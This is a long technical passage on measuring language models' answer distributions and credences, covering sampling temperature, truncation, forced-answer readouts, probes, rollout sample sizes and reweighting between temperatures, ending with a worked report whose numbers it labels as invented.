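Some studies of temperature use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how well a confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled six answers from the older GPT-3.5 to each of 1,000 questions, at a range of fixed temperatures. They derived confidence from the variation among the answers and evaluated it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right response gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

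Changing the temperature could improve the AUROC, but the improvements came with lower accuracy. Part of the gain may come from the small samples. At a temperature near 0, all six answers to most questions are identical, so the variation among them cannot rank those questions against each other. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, so it cannot show whether a confidence should be 0.7 or 0.35.

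Asking the question in different words worked better. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3.5 at T = 1 had an AUROC of 0.85 with one answer to each of six paraphrases, compared with 0.79 with six answers to a single wording. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, and it helped a chat-trained Llama 2 model much more than the base version. A post-trained model's answer shares therefore depend noticeably on the question's wording as well as on the sampler, and no temperature removes the dependence on wording.

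In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" to mean how closely a model's outputs follow a distribution the user requests. They gave 12 models requests such as generating one random number from a named distribution, then fine-tuned them on similar requests. On distributions left out of the training, fine-tuning typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original level. No sampling temperature let an original model match its fine-tuned versions on both the proportion of valid answers and the closeness of fit. Even when they chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest Qwen3 model did better without fine-tuning.

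One temperature may not be enough. Suppose a model asked to simulate a fair coin gives "heads" a probability of 0.80, "tails" 0.15 and an invalid token 0.05. At T = 2, these probabilities become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The two valid answers are still far from equally likely, and the invalid token is about three times as likely as before.

In these tasks, the share of samples that give an answer also doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. A model that says "heads" half the time because a user asked for a random side is not unsure about any fact. Training can greatly change such shares. For open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model originally put 90 per cent of its probability on an average of 3.5 possible first tokens. After 189 training steps on numerical distributions, it spread the same 90 per cent over an average of 536. This wider spread is not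 good evidence that the model became less confident in its opinions about cities.

### Why a fitted temperature need not reveal a credence

Suppose a pundit is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 predictions, and 70 of them come true. A statistician can correct the forecasts by applying a temperature of 2.6 (an exponent of 0.386) to the pundit's probabilities, which lowers the odds from 9:1 to 7:3. The resulting probability of 0.7 is a better guide to what will happen, but the pundit's actual credence was 0.9. The pundit would still pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if the prediction came true, which someone with a credence of 0.7 would refuse.

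A language model's credences can be poorly calibrated, so the best-calibrated answer shares need not be its credences. Fitting a temperature to outcomes also uses the answer key, which the model did not have when it answered. If the model is overconfident, the fitted temperature corrects for this and hides the error that an accurate measurement of its belief would show.

Fitting a temperature to outcomes could sometimes recover a model's belief. In the earlier example of reward-based training, a model's share for Y rose from 0.67 to 0.98, although it had learned nothing new about the questions. Training may have changed only how the model answers and left its internal credence at 0.67. The fitted temperature would then bring the share back to that credence. But training may instead have raised the credence itself to 0.98. The fitted temperature would be the same, but it would correct the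 model's mistaken belief rather than recover it.

Both cases would produce a share of 0.98 and an accuracy of 67 per cent, so outcomes cannot separate them, but other behaviour might. A model fits the first description if it states a probability near 0.67 and refuses to pay 90p for the £1 ticket. It fits the second if it states 0.98 and buys the ticket. Smolin and Wilder use this kind of test, combining reports with decisions.

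### Reading a forced answer from token scores

A forced answer avoids sampling any further reasoning, and when the candidates are single tokens, such as letters, the researcher need not sample answers either. *STEP* runs the network once at each prefix and applies the softmax to the logits of the M candidate answers alone:

q(a_j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), summed over the M candidates

Here z_j is the logit of the first token of answer a_j, and q equals the T = 1 probabilities of those tokens divided by their sum. Dividing the logits by a temperature other than 1 would sharpen or flatten q, so the formula implicitly uses T = 1 even though no sampling takes place.

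That choice affects how useful the readout is. *STEP* averages q for the model's final answer over all the steps of its reasoning to predict whether that answer is correct. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a broad set of academic multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.75. It was 0.71 when the readout recorded only whether the final answer had the highest probability at each step, which is what the readout becomes as T approaches 0. The probabilities therefore contain information about correctness beyond the ranking of the answers, but AUROC again tests only how the averages are ordered across questions, not their scale.

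Normalising over a fixed list of answers assumes that the probability outside the list would divide between the candidates in the same ratio as the probability already on them. Dropping null answers makes the same assumption. Suppose the next token is "A" with probability 0.3, "B" with 0.1 and "The" with 0.6. Normalising over A and B gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. But if "The" always begins the sentence "The answer is B", the true forced-answer shares are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

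Ballon and colleagues recorded how much probability fell outside the answer letters. This amount generally fell as reasoning progressed in the Qwen3 models and was always low in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Normalising therefore discards more of a Qwen3 model's distribution at early prefixes than at late ones, which could explain part of an apparent trend in the normalised figures.

They also found a case where formatting distorted the readout. In 27 per cent of its traces, Qwen3-8B wrote a typesetting command that draws a box around the final answer, which biased the forced answer towards "A". Over the last 10 per cent of the reasoning, accuracy fell and more probability went to tokens that were not answer letters. A researcher who looked only at normalised probabilities might have concluded that the model changed its mind at the last moment.

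### Forced answers to open-ended questions

The forecasting study *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, whose temperature sweep of an 8-billion-parameter model appears above, tested forced answers on the 32-billion-parameter version. The researchers gave the model an empty thinking passage, so it had to answer before reasoning. They read the probabilities of its possible answers from the token scores and compared them with how often those answers appeared when forced answers were sampled. The correlation was 0.982. The scores also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 rollouts.

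This close agreement is expected, because sampling at T = 1 draws answers with exactly the probabilities that the scores define. The result confirms that the readout, which takes less compute, can replace sampled forced answers. But it provides little evidence about temperature, because a correlation can stay high even when every share is wrong. For example, if each question has two one-token answers and the T = 1 share of one of them is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shares at T = 0.5 correlate with those at T = 1 at 0.984, even though a share of 0.7 at T = 1 becomes 0.84 at T = 0.5.

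Open-ended questions have no fixed list of candidates, so the researchers took the eight most probable answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If those eight hold only 40 per cent of the total probability, an answer with a probability of 0.2 will appear to have 0.5. Using only eight answers also limits how uncertain the model can seem, because their entropy cannot exceed ln 8, or 2.08. The reported entropies ranged from 0 to 2.1, so this limit may have determined the values for the most uncertain questions.

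This entropy still helped predict accuracy. The forced answer was right 54 per cent of the time in the third of questions with the lowest entropy, 35 per cent in the middle third and 9 per cent in the highest third. But an entropy near 0 means one answer has almost all the listed probability, so with 54 per cent accuracy the readout was heavily overconfident. Avoiding a temperature for the reasoning does not make the resulting probabilities calibrated.

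### Answering now and continuing to reason

Forced answers and rollouts estimate different quantities. The forced share of A is P(A | prefix, stop now). The rollout share is an average of the forced shares at the ends of all the possible chains of reasoning:

rollout share of A = Σ P(rest of the reasoning | prefix) × P(A | prefix, rest of the reasoning), summed over every way the reasoning could continue

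The sampler determines the weights in this average. The forced readout has no such weights, so we can't use it to tell which sampler's weights are right. If the forced share matches the rollout share at T = 0.6 but not at T = 1, the reason may only be that more reasoning would change the model's answer.

In the forecasting study, the forced answer matched the most common answer after full reasoning on 67 per cent of the test questions, and on 64 and 56 per cent of the questions in two sets from a news source outside the training data. Separately, a passage of the model's own reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer on 67 per cent of the test questions.

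The second figure describes individual chains, so it does not show that the rollout distribution is sharper than the forced one. Suppose the forced shares are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. After reasoning, 60 per cent of chains give X a probability of 0.95 and the other 40 per cent give it 0.05. Every chain has become more decisive, but the rollout share of X is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, almost the same as the forced share of 0.6.

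How much the reasoning matters depends on the task. In the forecasting study, full reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions. A passage of reasoning corrected a wrong forced answer 4 per cent of the time and left it unchanged 72 per cent of the time. On GPQA Diamond, the models that Ballon and colleagues tested scored 31 to 42 per cent with no reasoning and 49 to 73 per cent with full reasoning. A forced answer at the start would be a fair guide to the final answer in the forecasting study but a poor one on GPQA Diamond.

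Ballon and colleagues also compared the two measurements from the same prefixes. They took partial reasoning that had led one model to a wrong forced answer and gave it to another, usually stronger, model. The second model either had to answer at once or could finish the reasoning first.

| Correct answers by the second model on GPQA Diamond | Answering at once | Finishing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
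| After 20% of the first model's reasoning | 21–34% | 43–68% |
| After 80% of the first model's reasoning | 16–25% | 26–50% |

The ranges cover different pairs of models. The differences are probably larger than they would be for ordinary prefixes, because the researchers selected prefixes that had already produced an error. Also, one model was continuing another's work. Still, the results show that the two measurements can differ greatly on the same text, even late in the reasoning.

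### Probes along the reasoning

Probes read a model's internal activity, which is the same at every temperature once the prefix is fixed, so they seem to avoid the sampler entirely. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four answer letters a model would finally choose, given only its activity up to some point in the reasoning. They studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, and compared the probes with forced answers read from the model's scores for each letter.

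On a corrected version of MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, both methods often identified the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning. The best R1 probe was right 88 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, both methods started much lower and improved gradually, and the best R1 probe averaged 68 per cent. The probes had to combine activity from many tokens. A simpler probe that used one token at a time reached only 32 per cent on MMLU, close to chance.

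When the probe and the forced answer disagreed, neither was consistently the better predictor of the model's final choice:

| Model and questions | Better predictor when the two disagreed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | Forced answer early on, with the difference shrinking later |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | Forced answer, slightly |
| gpt-oss, MMLU | Probe |
| gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | Forced answer |

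The probes were trained only on MMLU questions, which may explain their weaker results on GPQA Diamond. In smaller models distilled from R1, the probes usually did better. Forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probes became more accurate. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may rely too heavily on whatever the model is calculating when the experimenter interrupts it, as could happen in the binary-digits problem.

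In individual traces, the probe can track a change in the model's answer. One question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. The R1 probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90 per cent, but once the reasoning addressed the difference between the two versions, both the text and the probe moved to another answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe gave the final answer at least 90 per cent throughout. Changing the temperature slightly would probably have little effect on rollouts from those traces.

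### Where a probe's numbers come from

The scale of a probe's output comes only from its training labels. *Reasoning Theater* trained its probes to predict the final answers of sampled traces. Such training pushes a probe to match how often each answer followed a given pattern of activity, so an ideal probe would estimate the answer distribution of the sampler that produced the labels. That sampler used T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 for R1 and T = 1 without truncation for gpt-oss, so the two sets of probes estimate answer distributions under different sampling settings.

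The difference can be large. In the earlier example with ten chances to correct a mistake, the share of Y was 0.65 at T = 1 and 0 at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95. Ideal probes trained on completions from those two samplers would output 0.65 and 0 for the same internal activity, and each would be perfectly calibrated against its own labels.

A probe trained on whether answers are correct avoids that dependence, but its scale depends on outcomes instead. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained such probes on the 8-billion-parameter forecaster. The chosen probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, its answer was right only 70 per cent of the time. A calibrated probe will give about 0.7 in such cases, whether the model doubts its answer or firmly believes it.

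The paper concludes that the model's overconfidence is a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge, but its results leave room for another reading. The probe and the stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), so the probe's advantage on those questions was in how its probabilities were scaled. A table that converts a stated 0.93 to 0.7 could make much the same correction without using the model's internals. In a mathematics test of a model trained to state calibrated confidences, rescaled stated probabilities had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

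A probe's design also affects how confident its estimates are. Among the forecasting probes, those that weighted tokens by learned attention were persistently overconfident. Others, which relied on how pairs of internal signals vary together, ranked answers equally well and were far better calibrated. The model's beliefs were the same for both kinds of probe, so the difference in confidence came from the probes.

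Choosing the sampler whose answers a probe predicts most accurately would not help either, because lower temperatures make answers more predictable whatever the model believes. In the toy example, the best possible probe at the first prefix would correctly predict the final answer 67 per cent of the time at T = 1 and every time under greedy decoding.

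## Running the estimate and reporting how much the settings matter

Comparing results with correct answers, forced answers or probes cannot show which sampler is the right one. A resampling study therefore has to state which answer distribution it estimates and show how much its conclusions depend on that choice. This takes planning, because comparing two settings usually needs far more rollouts than estimating how often one answer appears under a single setting.

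### The procedure

1. Decide which answer distribution the estimate should describe before drawing any rollouts. Write down the conclusions to test as well, so that chance patterns in the data cannot suggest them. La Rosa defined a temperature-sensitive model (one that lost at least 15 points of accuracy, for example) before running the last four models.

2. Set every sampling option explicitly. For untruncated sampling at T = 1, the neutral values in vLLM's *Sampling Parameters* are a temperature of 1, top-p 1, top-k −1, min-p 0, a repetition penalty of 1, and presence and frequency penalties of 0. Leaving an option blank is risky. In reinforcement learning, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, trace unintended truncation to software defaults and to settings inherited from a model's files. The same vLLM page lists a default limit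 of 16 new tokens, which would turn almost every rollout into a null answer.

3. Name the engine and the order in which it applies temperature and truncation. A quick test can confirm both. Find a position where one token has a probability of about 0.04 and draw the next token 1,000 times. At T = 1 without truncation, that token should appear about 40 times. If it never appears, something is removing it.

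4. Use one sampler for the base trace and the rollouts, or report both samplers and avoid claims about average trends along the trace. Count the length limit from the question, so that late prefixes do not get extra room.

5. Hold the prefix fixed and repeat the rollouts at several temperatures, each with and without truncation. Testing the two separately is not enough, because T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 together remove branches that neither removes alone.

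6. Report null answers as a separate category, divided into rollouts that hit the length limit and rollouts with no readable answer. Dropping them favours answers that take less reasoning to reach.

7. Publish the full sampler, the prompt template, the prefix, the model file and the raw counts. Counts let a reader recompute the shares under another rule for null answers.

Repeating a key result in a second engine is also worthwhile. When La Rosa did this, Llama-3.2-3B lost 38 points of accuracy on GSM8K between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 in llama.cpp and 40 points in the other engine, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the loss.

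### How many rollouts to draw

The standard error of a share p estimated from N rollouts is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. In the toy example, where X has a share of 0.33 at T = 1, 16 rollouts give a standard error of √(0.33 × 0.67 / 16), or 0.12. If X appears in 5 of the 16, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.14 to 0.56.

Comparing two settings is harder, because both estimates contain noise and the difference may be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, a researcher needs about

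rollouts per setting = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison | Shares of X | Rollouts per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Toy example, T = 1 and T = 0.6 | 0.33 and 0.386 | about 1,100 |
| Toy example, T = 1 and T = 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.415 | about 500 |
| Five 20 per cent chances to correct a mistake, T = 1 and T = 0.6 | 0.33 and 0.62 | about 40 |

Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a setting does not matter. With 100 rollouts at each temperature in the first comparison, the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 0.13 either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 0.05 either side takes about 700 rollouts per setting. Anyone who claims that temperature had no effect should also report the interval for the difference.

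Sampling at that rate along a whole trace soon becomes expensive. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give the number of rollouts for a trace of K tokens, cut every s tokens, as

N × (K/s, rounded up, + 1)

A 600-token trace with a cut every 16 tokens and 16 rollouts per cut takes 624 rollouts. At an average of 300 tokens per rollout, that is about 190,000 tokens. With 1,100 rollouts per cut, it would be about 13 million tokens for each setting. Longer traces have more cuts and longer continuations, so the total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the trace length.

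A plan that needs less compute is to scan the trace with a few rollouts per cut, choose a handful of prefixes, and then draw large samples from those prefixes under every setting. The large samples should be new, because a prefix that stood out in the scan probably did so partly by luck, and reusing its rollouts would bias the final estimate.

Studies that average over many questions are also subject to error from the choice of questions. La Rosa accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the 50 questions in each test, keeping all the rollouts for a question together. Testing many settings also makes it likely that one will look different by chance. In La Rosa's comparisons of truncation rules on models that held their accuracy, the largest gain at T = 0.7 or T = 1 was 3.3 percentage points. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the data could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

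Some uses need very few rollouts. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each of many traces three-quarters of the way through and had the model regenerate the rest once. Traces with correct answers reproduced their answer more often than traces with wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For one model on olympiad-level science questions, the rates were 66 and 22 per cent. One new rollout per trace was therefore enough to help decide which traces to trust when pooling votes, although a single rollout can only give an estimate of 0 or 1 for the credence at one prefix.

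Unlike a share, entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average. The shortfall is roughly (number of possible answers − 1) / 2N, where N is the number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, it is about 0.03 for two possible answers and 0.25 for nine. Entropies from different numbers of rollouts are therefore not directly comparable, and the shortfall is larger at settings that produce a greater number of rare answers.

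### Borrowing rollouts from neighbouring prefixes

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues tested how quickly the noise shrinks as rollouts are added. For two questions, they drew 1,000 rollouts after each likely next token, split them into groups, and measured how much the groups' answer distributions differed. The difference fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rollouts. The slope on a logarithmic plot was −0.49, and an exact match would be −0.5. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rollouts.

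They also found that answer distributions mostly stay level or drift slowly along a trace, with sudden changes at a few forks. Away from the forks, neighbouring prefixes have similar distributions, so pooling their counts reduces the noise. They first detect the sudden changes and divide the trace there. Within each segment, they average the counts from nearby positions, giving closer positions more weight.

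With a measurement every four tokens, smoothing made 5 rollouts about as accurate as 25 unsmoothed ones, and 30 about as accurate as 100. With 100 rollouts it gave no benefit. With a measurement at every token, smoothing reduced the number of rollouts needed for the same accuracy by larger factors, 22 with 5 rollouts and 7 with 30, because there were more neighbouring measurements to pool.

The savings from smoothing are smallest where the answer changes most. Smoothing still helped near forks that moved at least 0.10 of the probability between answers, but the advantage disappeared for forks of at least 0.15, and for forks of at least 0.20 smoothing did slightly worse than the raw counts. With 30 rollouts per position, measuring every 16 tokens instead of every 4 raised the average error near forks from 0.07 to 0.16, and at the wider spacing the method in effect missed the fork.

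A researcher can therefore use smoothing to find interesting stretches of a trace, then draw fresh, unsmoothed rollouts at the forks. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the smoothed estimates without the method's error bars, because intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time did so only 48 to 64 per cent of the time. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, with fairly short rollouts at T = 1. Truncation can turn a gradual change into a jump, so the savings from smoothing may be smaller under other samplers.

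### Using exact probabilities instead of draws

Some of the variance in rollouts comes from random choices whose probabilities the model already provides. In the toy example, the variance of a single rollout is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221. The choice between *a* and *b* contributes 0.073 of this, and the choice of answer after *a* contributes the rest.

A researcher who can read the token probabilities doesn't have to sample the first token. With 60 rollouts, the researcher can start 36 after *a* and 24 after *b*, then multiply the share of X in each group by that token's probability (0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*) and add the results. This removes the noise from the first choice and lowers the standard error from 0.061 to 0.050.

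Forking Paths Analysis instead splits the rollouts equally between the likely tokens, which can be less efficient for estimating the overall share. If two branches have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and lead to the same mixture of answers, an equal split gives 1.8 times the variance of ordinary counting, because the first branch carries 95% of the weight in the estimate but gets only half the rollouts.

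A researcher can also include the unlikely tokens that that method skips. *Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (2018) describes handling the few most probable options exactly and sampling from the rest. In the earlier example with 25 unlikely words that start a check, the researcher would give the leading token its exact weight of 0.5, start the other rollouts with words drawn at random from the 25, and give that group the remaining 0.5. This keeps the checks in the estimate without running a separate batch for each word. The variance falls most when a few options hold most of the probability.

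A similar saving is possible at the last step of a rollout if the answer is a single token, such as a letter. The program samples the reasoning, reads the exact probability of each answer at the end, and averages those probabilities over the rollouts. In the toy example, it would record 0.55 for X after *a* and 0 after *b*. The variance per rollout falls from 0.221 to 0.073, so 16 rollouts are as informative as 49 would be with counting sampled answers.

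*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) relies on the same principle, that replacing a random result with its exact average never increases the variance. The reduction may be small, though, because long reasoning has often stated its answer before it ends, and the recorded probability is then close to 0 or 1. The exact probabilities must also match the target, so for rollouts at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, the researcher has to apply both settings to the answer token's probabilities before averaging.

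### Converting rollouts from T = 0.6 to T = 1

Reweighting can convert existing rollouts from one temperature to another, at a cost in precision that can be calculated. Here the weight of each rollout is

weight = probability of the path at T = 1 / probability of the path at T = 0.6

Suppose 1,000 toy rollouts at T = 0.6 contain the three paths in their expected proportions.

| Path | Rollouts at T = 0.6 | Weight | Weighted total |
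|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then X | 386 | 0.854 | 330 |
| *a*, then Y | 277 | 0.977 | 270 |
| *b*, then Y | 337 | 1.186 | 400 |

The weighted share of X is 0.33, which is the correct value at T = 1. The weights are all close to 1, so the conversion loses little precision.

In a long chain, a few rollouts can end up with most of the total weight. The usual measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues show that, for large samples,

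effective sample size / N ≈ 1 / (average squared weight)

Consider one fork where the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 0.6 the sampler draws them with probabilities of 0.663 and 0.337, so the weights are 0.6/0.663 and 0.4/0.337. Averaging their squares over the draws at T = 0.6 gives

0.6²/0.663 + 0.4²/0.337 = 1.0176

With independent forks, the average squared weight of the whole path is the product of the averages at the forks. After 200 of them it is

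1.0176²⁰⁰ ≈ 33

The effective sample size is therefore about 1/33 of the actual sample size, so 1,000 rollouts at T = 0.6 are about as informative as 30 at T = 1. The loss is much smaller when the two temperatures are close.

| Rollouts drawn at | Reduction after 20 forks | Reduction after 200 forks |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| T = 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| T = 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| T = 0.6 | 1.4 | 33 |

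Uneven forks reduce the effective sample more. At a 90/10 fork, the T = 0.6 sampler takes the less likely branch only 2.5 per cent of the time, so each rollout that takes it gets a weight of 4 at that point. Seventeen such forks reduce the effective sample as much as 200 forks of 60/40. Many forks affect only the wording, not the answer, but they still increase the spread of the weights.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes capping the weights, a common remedy in training. Capping limits the variance but adds some bias, which may defeat the purpose when estimating a credence. A cap low enough to make all the weights equal would leave the T = 0.6 shares unchanged, and a looser cap can still leave part of the difference that the researcher wanted to remove.

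The procedure above produces rollouts at several temperatures, which a study can combine. *Importance Tempering* (2007) explains how to weight the separate estimates to maximize the combined effective sample size. If a study has 500 rollouts each at T = 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and each rollout passes through 200 forks with 60/40 odds, the three sets are worth about 500, 305 and 15 rollouts at T = 1. The set at T = 0.8 is therefore worth including, but the set at T = 0.6 adds almost nothing.

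The chance of drawing a token at T = 0.6 depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary, so the conversion also needs more than the chosen token's saved probability. Wang and colleagues point out that vLLM's default probabilities ignore the sampler settings, so using them gives a ratio of 1 and the correction does nothing, with no error message.

### Why reweighting cannot restore a truncated branch

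*When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) states that reweighting works only if the sampler can draw every token with nonzero probability under the target distribution. Changing the temperature alone meets this condition, but truncation violates it if it removes even one of those tokens.

Wang and colleagues measured a related failure in training. When a model learns from rollouts sampled from a truncated distribution but the training calculation uses the full distribution, the mismatch can steadily raise or lower the entropy of the model's token choices. In a 2-billion-parameter model, reweighting the sampled tokens removed only 2 per cent of this drift.

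The average weight can still be used to measure how much probability truncation removes. In the earlier chain of 20 forks, each split 96 to 4, top-p 0.95 always takes the same path. That path has a true probability of 0.44, so every rollout has a weight of 0.44. Without truncation the average weight would be 1, so the shortfall shows that truncation excludes 56 per cent of the T = 1 distribution.

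If all these rollouts end in X, the true share of X at T = 1 could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1, depending on how the missing paths end. Reweighting programs usually rescale the weights to add up to 1, which hides the shortfall and gives X a share of 1. Only new rollouts without truncation can narrow the range.

### A published conclusion tested at six temperatures

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, studied whether the correct answer gains probability as a model's answers become less varied. They measured this with a coefficient that is positive when the two tend to happen together. To test robustness, they repeated the measurement at six temperatures from 0.2 to 1, using four models and 100 GSM8K questions. All 24 coefficients were positive, from 0.39 to 0.91. Drawing 32 rollouts per prefix instead of 16, with more closely spaced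 cuts, changed each model's coefficient by less than 0.09.

The relationship stayed positive at every temperature tested, but the ranking of the models changed. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coefficient at three temperatures and an instruction-tuned Qwen model had the highest at the other three, with no clear trend. The test probably used the study's default top-p of 0.9 throughout, so it does not show whether either result holds without truncation.

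### A worked report with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to describe the untruncated T = 1 distribution at one prefix of a mathematics problem. Before drawing the rollouts, the researcher writes down two conclusions to test: 42 is the leading answer, and 56 has a share of at least 0.10.

| Item | Reported setting |
|---|---|
| Model | An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with open weights at 16-bit precision; file hash and engine version published |
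| Prefix | The question and the first 900 tokens of the base trace; full text and prompt template published |
| Base trace | The first trace drawn at T = 1 without truncation, kept whatever its answer |
| Rollouts | 500 new rollouts per setting |
| Temperature | 1, 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Truncation | None, or top-p 0.95 after temperature; top-k and min-p off |
| Penalties | Repetition 1, presence 0, frequency 0 |
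| Length limit | 8,000 tokens, including the prefix |
| Null answer | The rollout hits the limit or contains no final-answer sentence |

| Rollout sampler | 42 | 56 | Other | Null | Share of 56, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 335 | 105 | 30 | 30 | 0.21 (0.18–0.25) |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 352 | 108 | 22 | 18 | 0.22 (0.18–0.25) |
| T = 0.8 | 390 | 71 | 21 | 18 | 0.14 (0.11–0.18) |
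| T = 0.8, top-p 0.95 | 398 | 73 | 15 | 14 | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) |
| T = 0.6 | 442 | 33 | 13 | 12 | 0.07 (0.05–0.09) |
| T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 481 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 (0–0.01) |

Of the 30 null answers at T = 1, 22 hit the length limit and 8 had no readable answer. At the other settings, all null answers hit the limit.

The first conclusion holds at all six settings. It would hold even if every null answer had been 56, since 42 would still lead by 335 to 135 at T = 1, where the margin is smallest. The size of the lead varies more with the settings, with the share of 42 ranging from 0.67 to 0.96.

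The second conclusion holds at T = 1 and T = 0.8 but fails at T = 0.6. Even if every null answer at T = 0.6 without truncation were counted as 56, the share of 56 would rise only to 0.09. The researcher can report that 56 has a share of about 0.21 in the target distribution, but has to add that a system running at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 would almost never give that answer.

The token probabilities explain the difference. Most rollouts that end in 42 pass two points where the model could start a check that leads to 56. At each point, the probability of starting the check is 0.12 at T = 1, 0.08 at T = 0.8, and 0.035 at T = 0.6. Top-p 0.95 keeps the branch at T = 0.8 but removes it at both points at T = 0.6.
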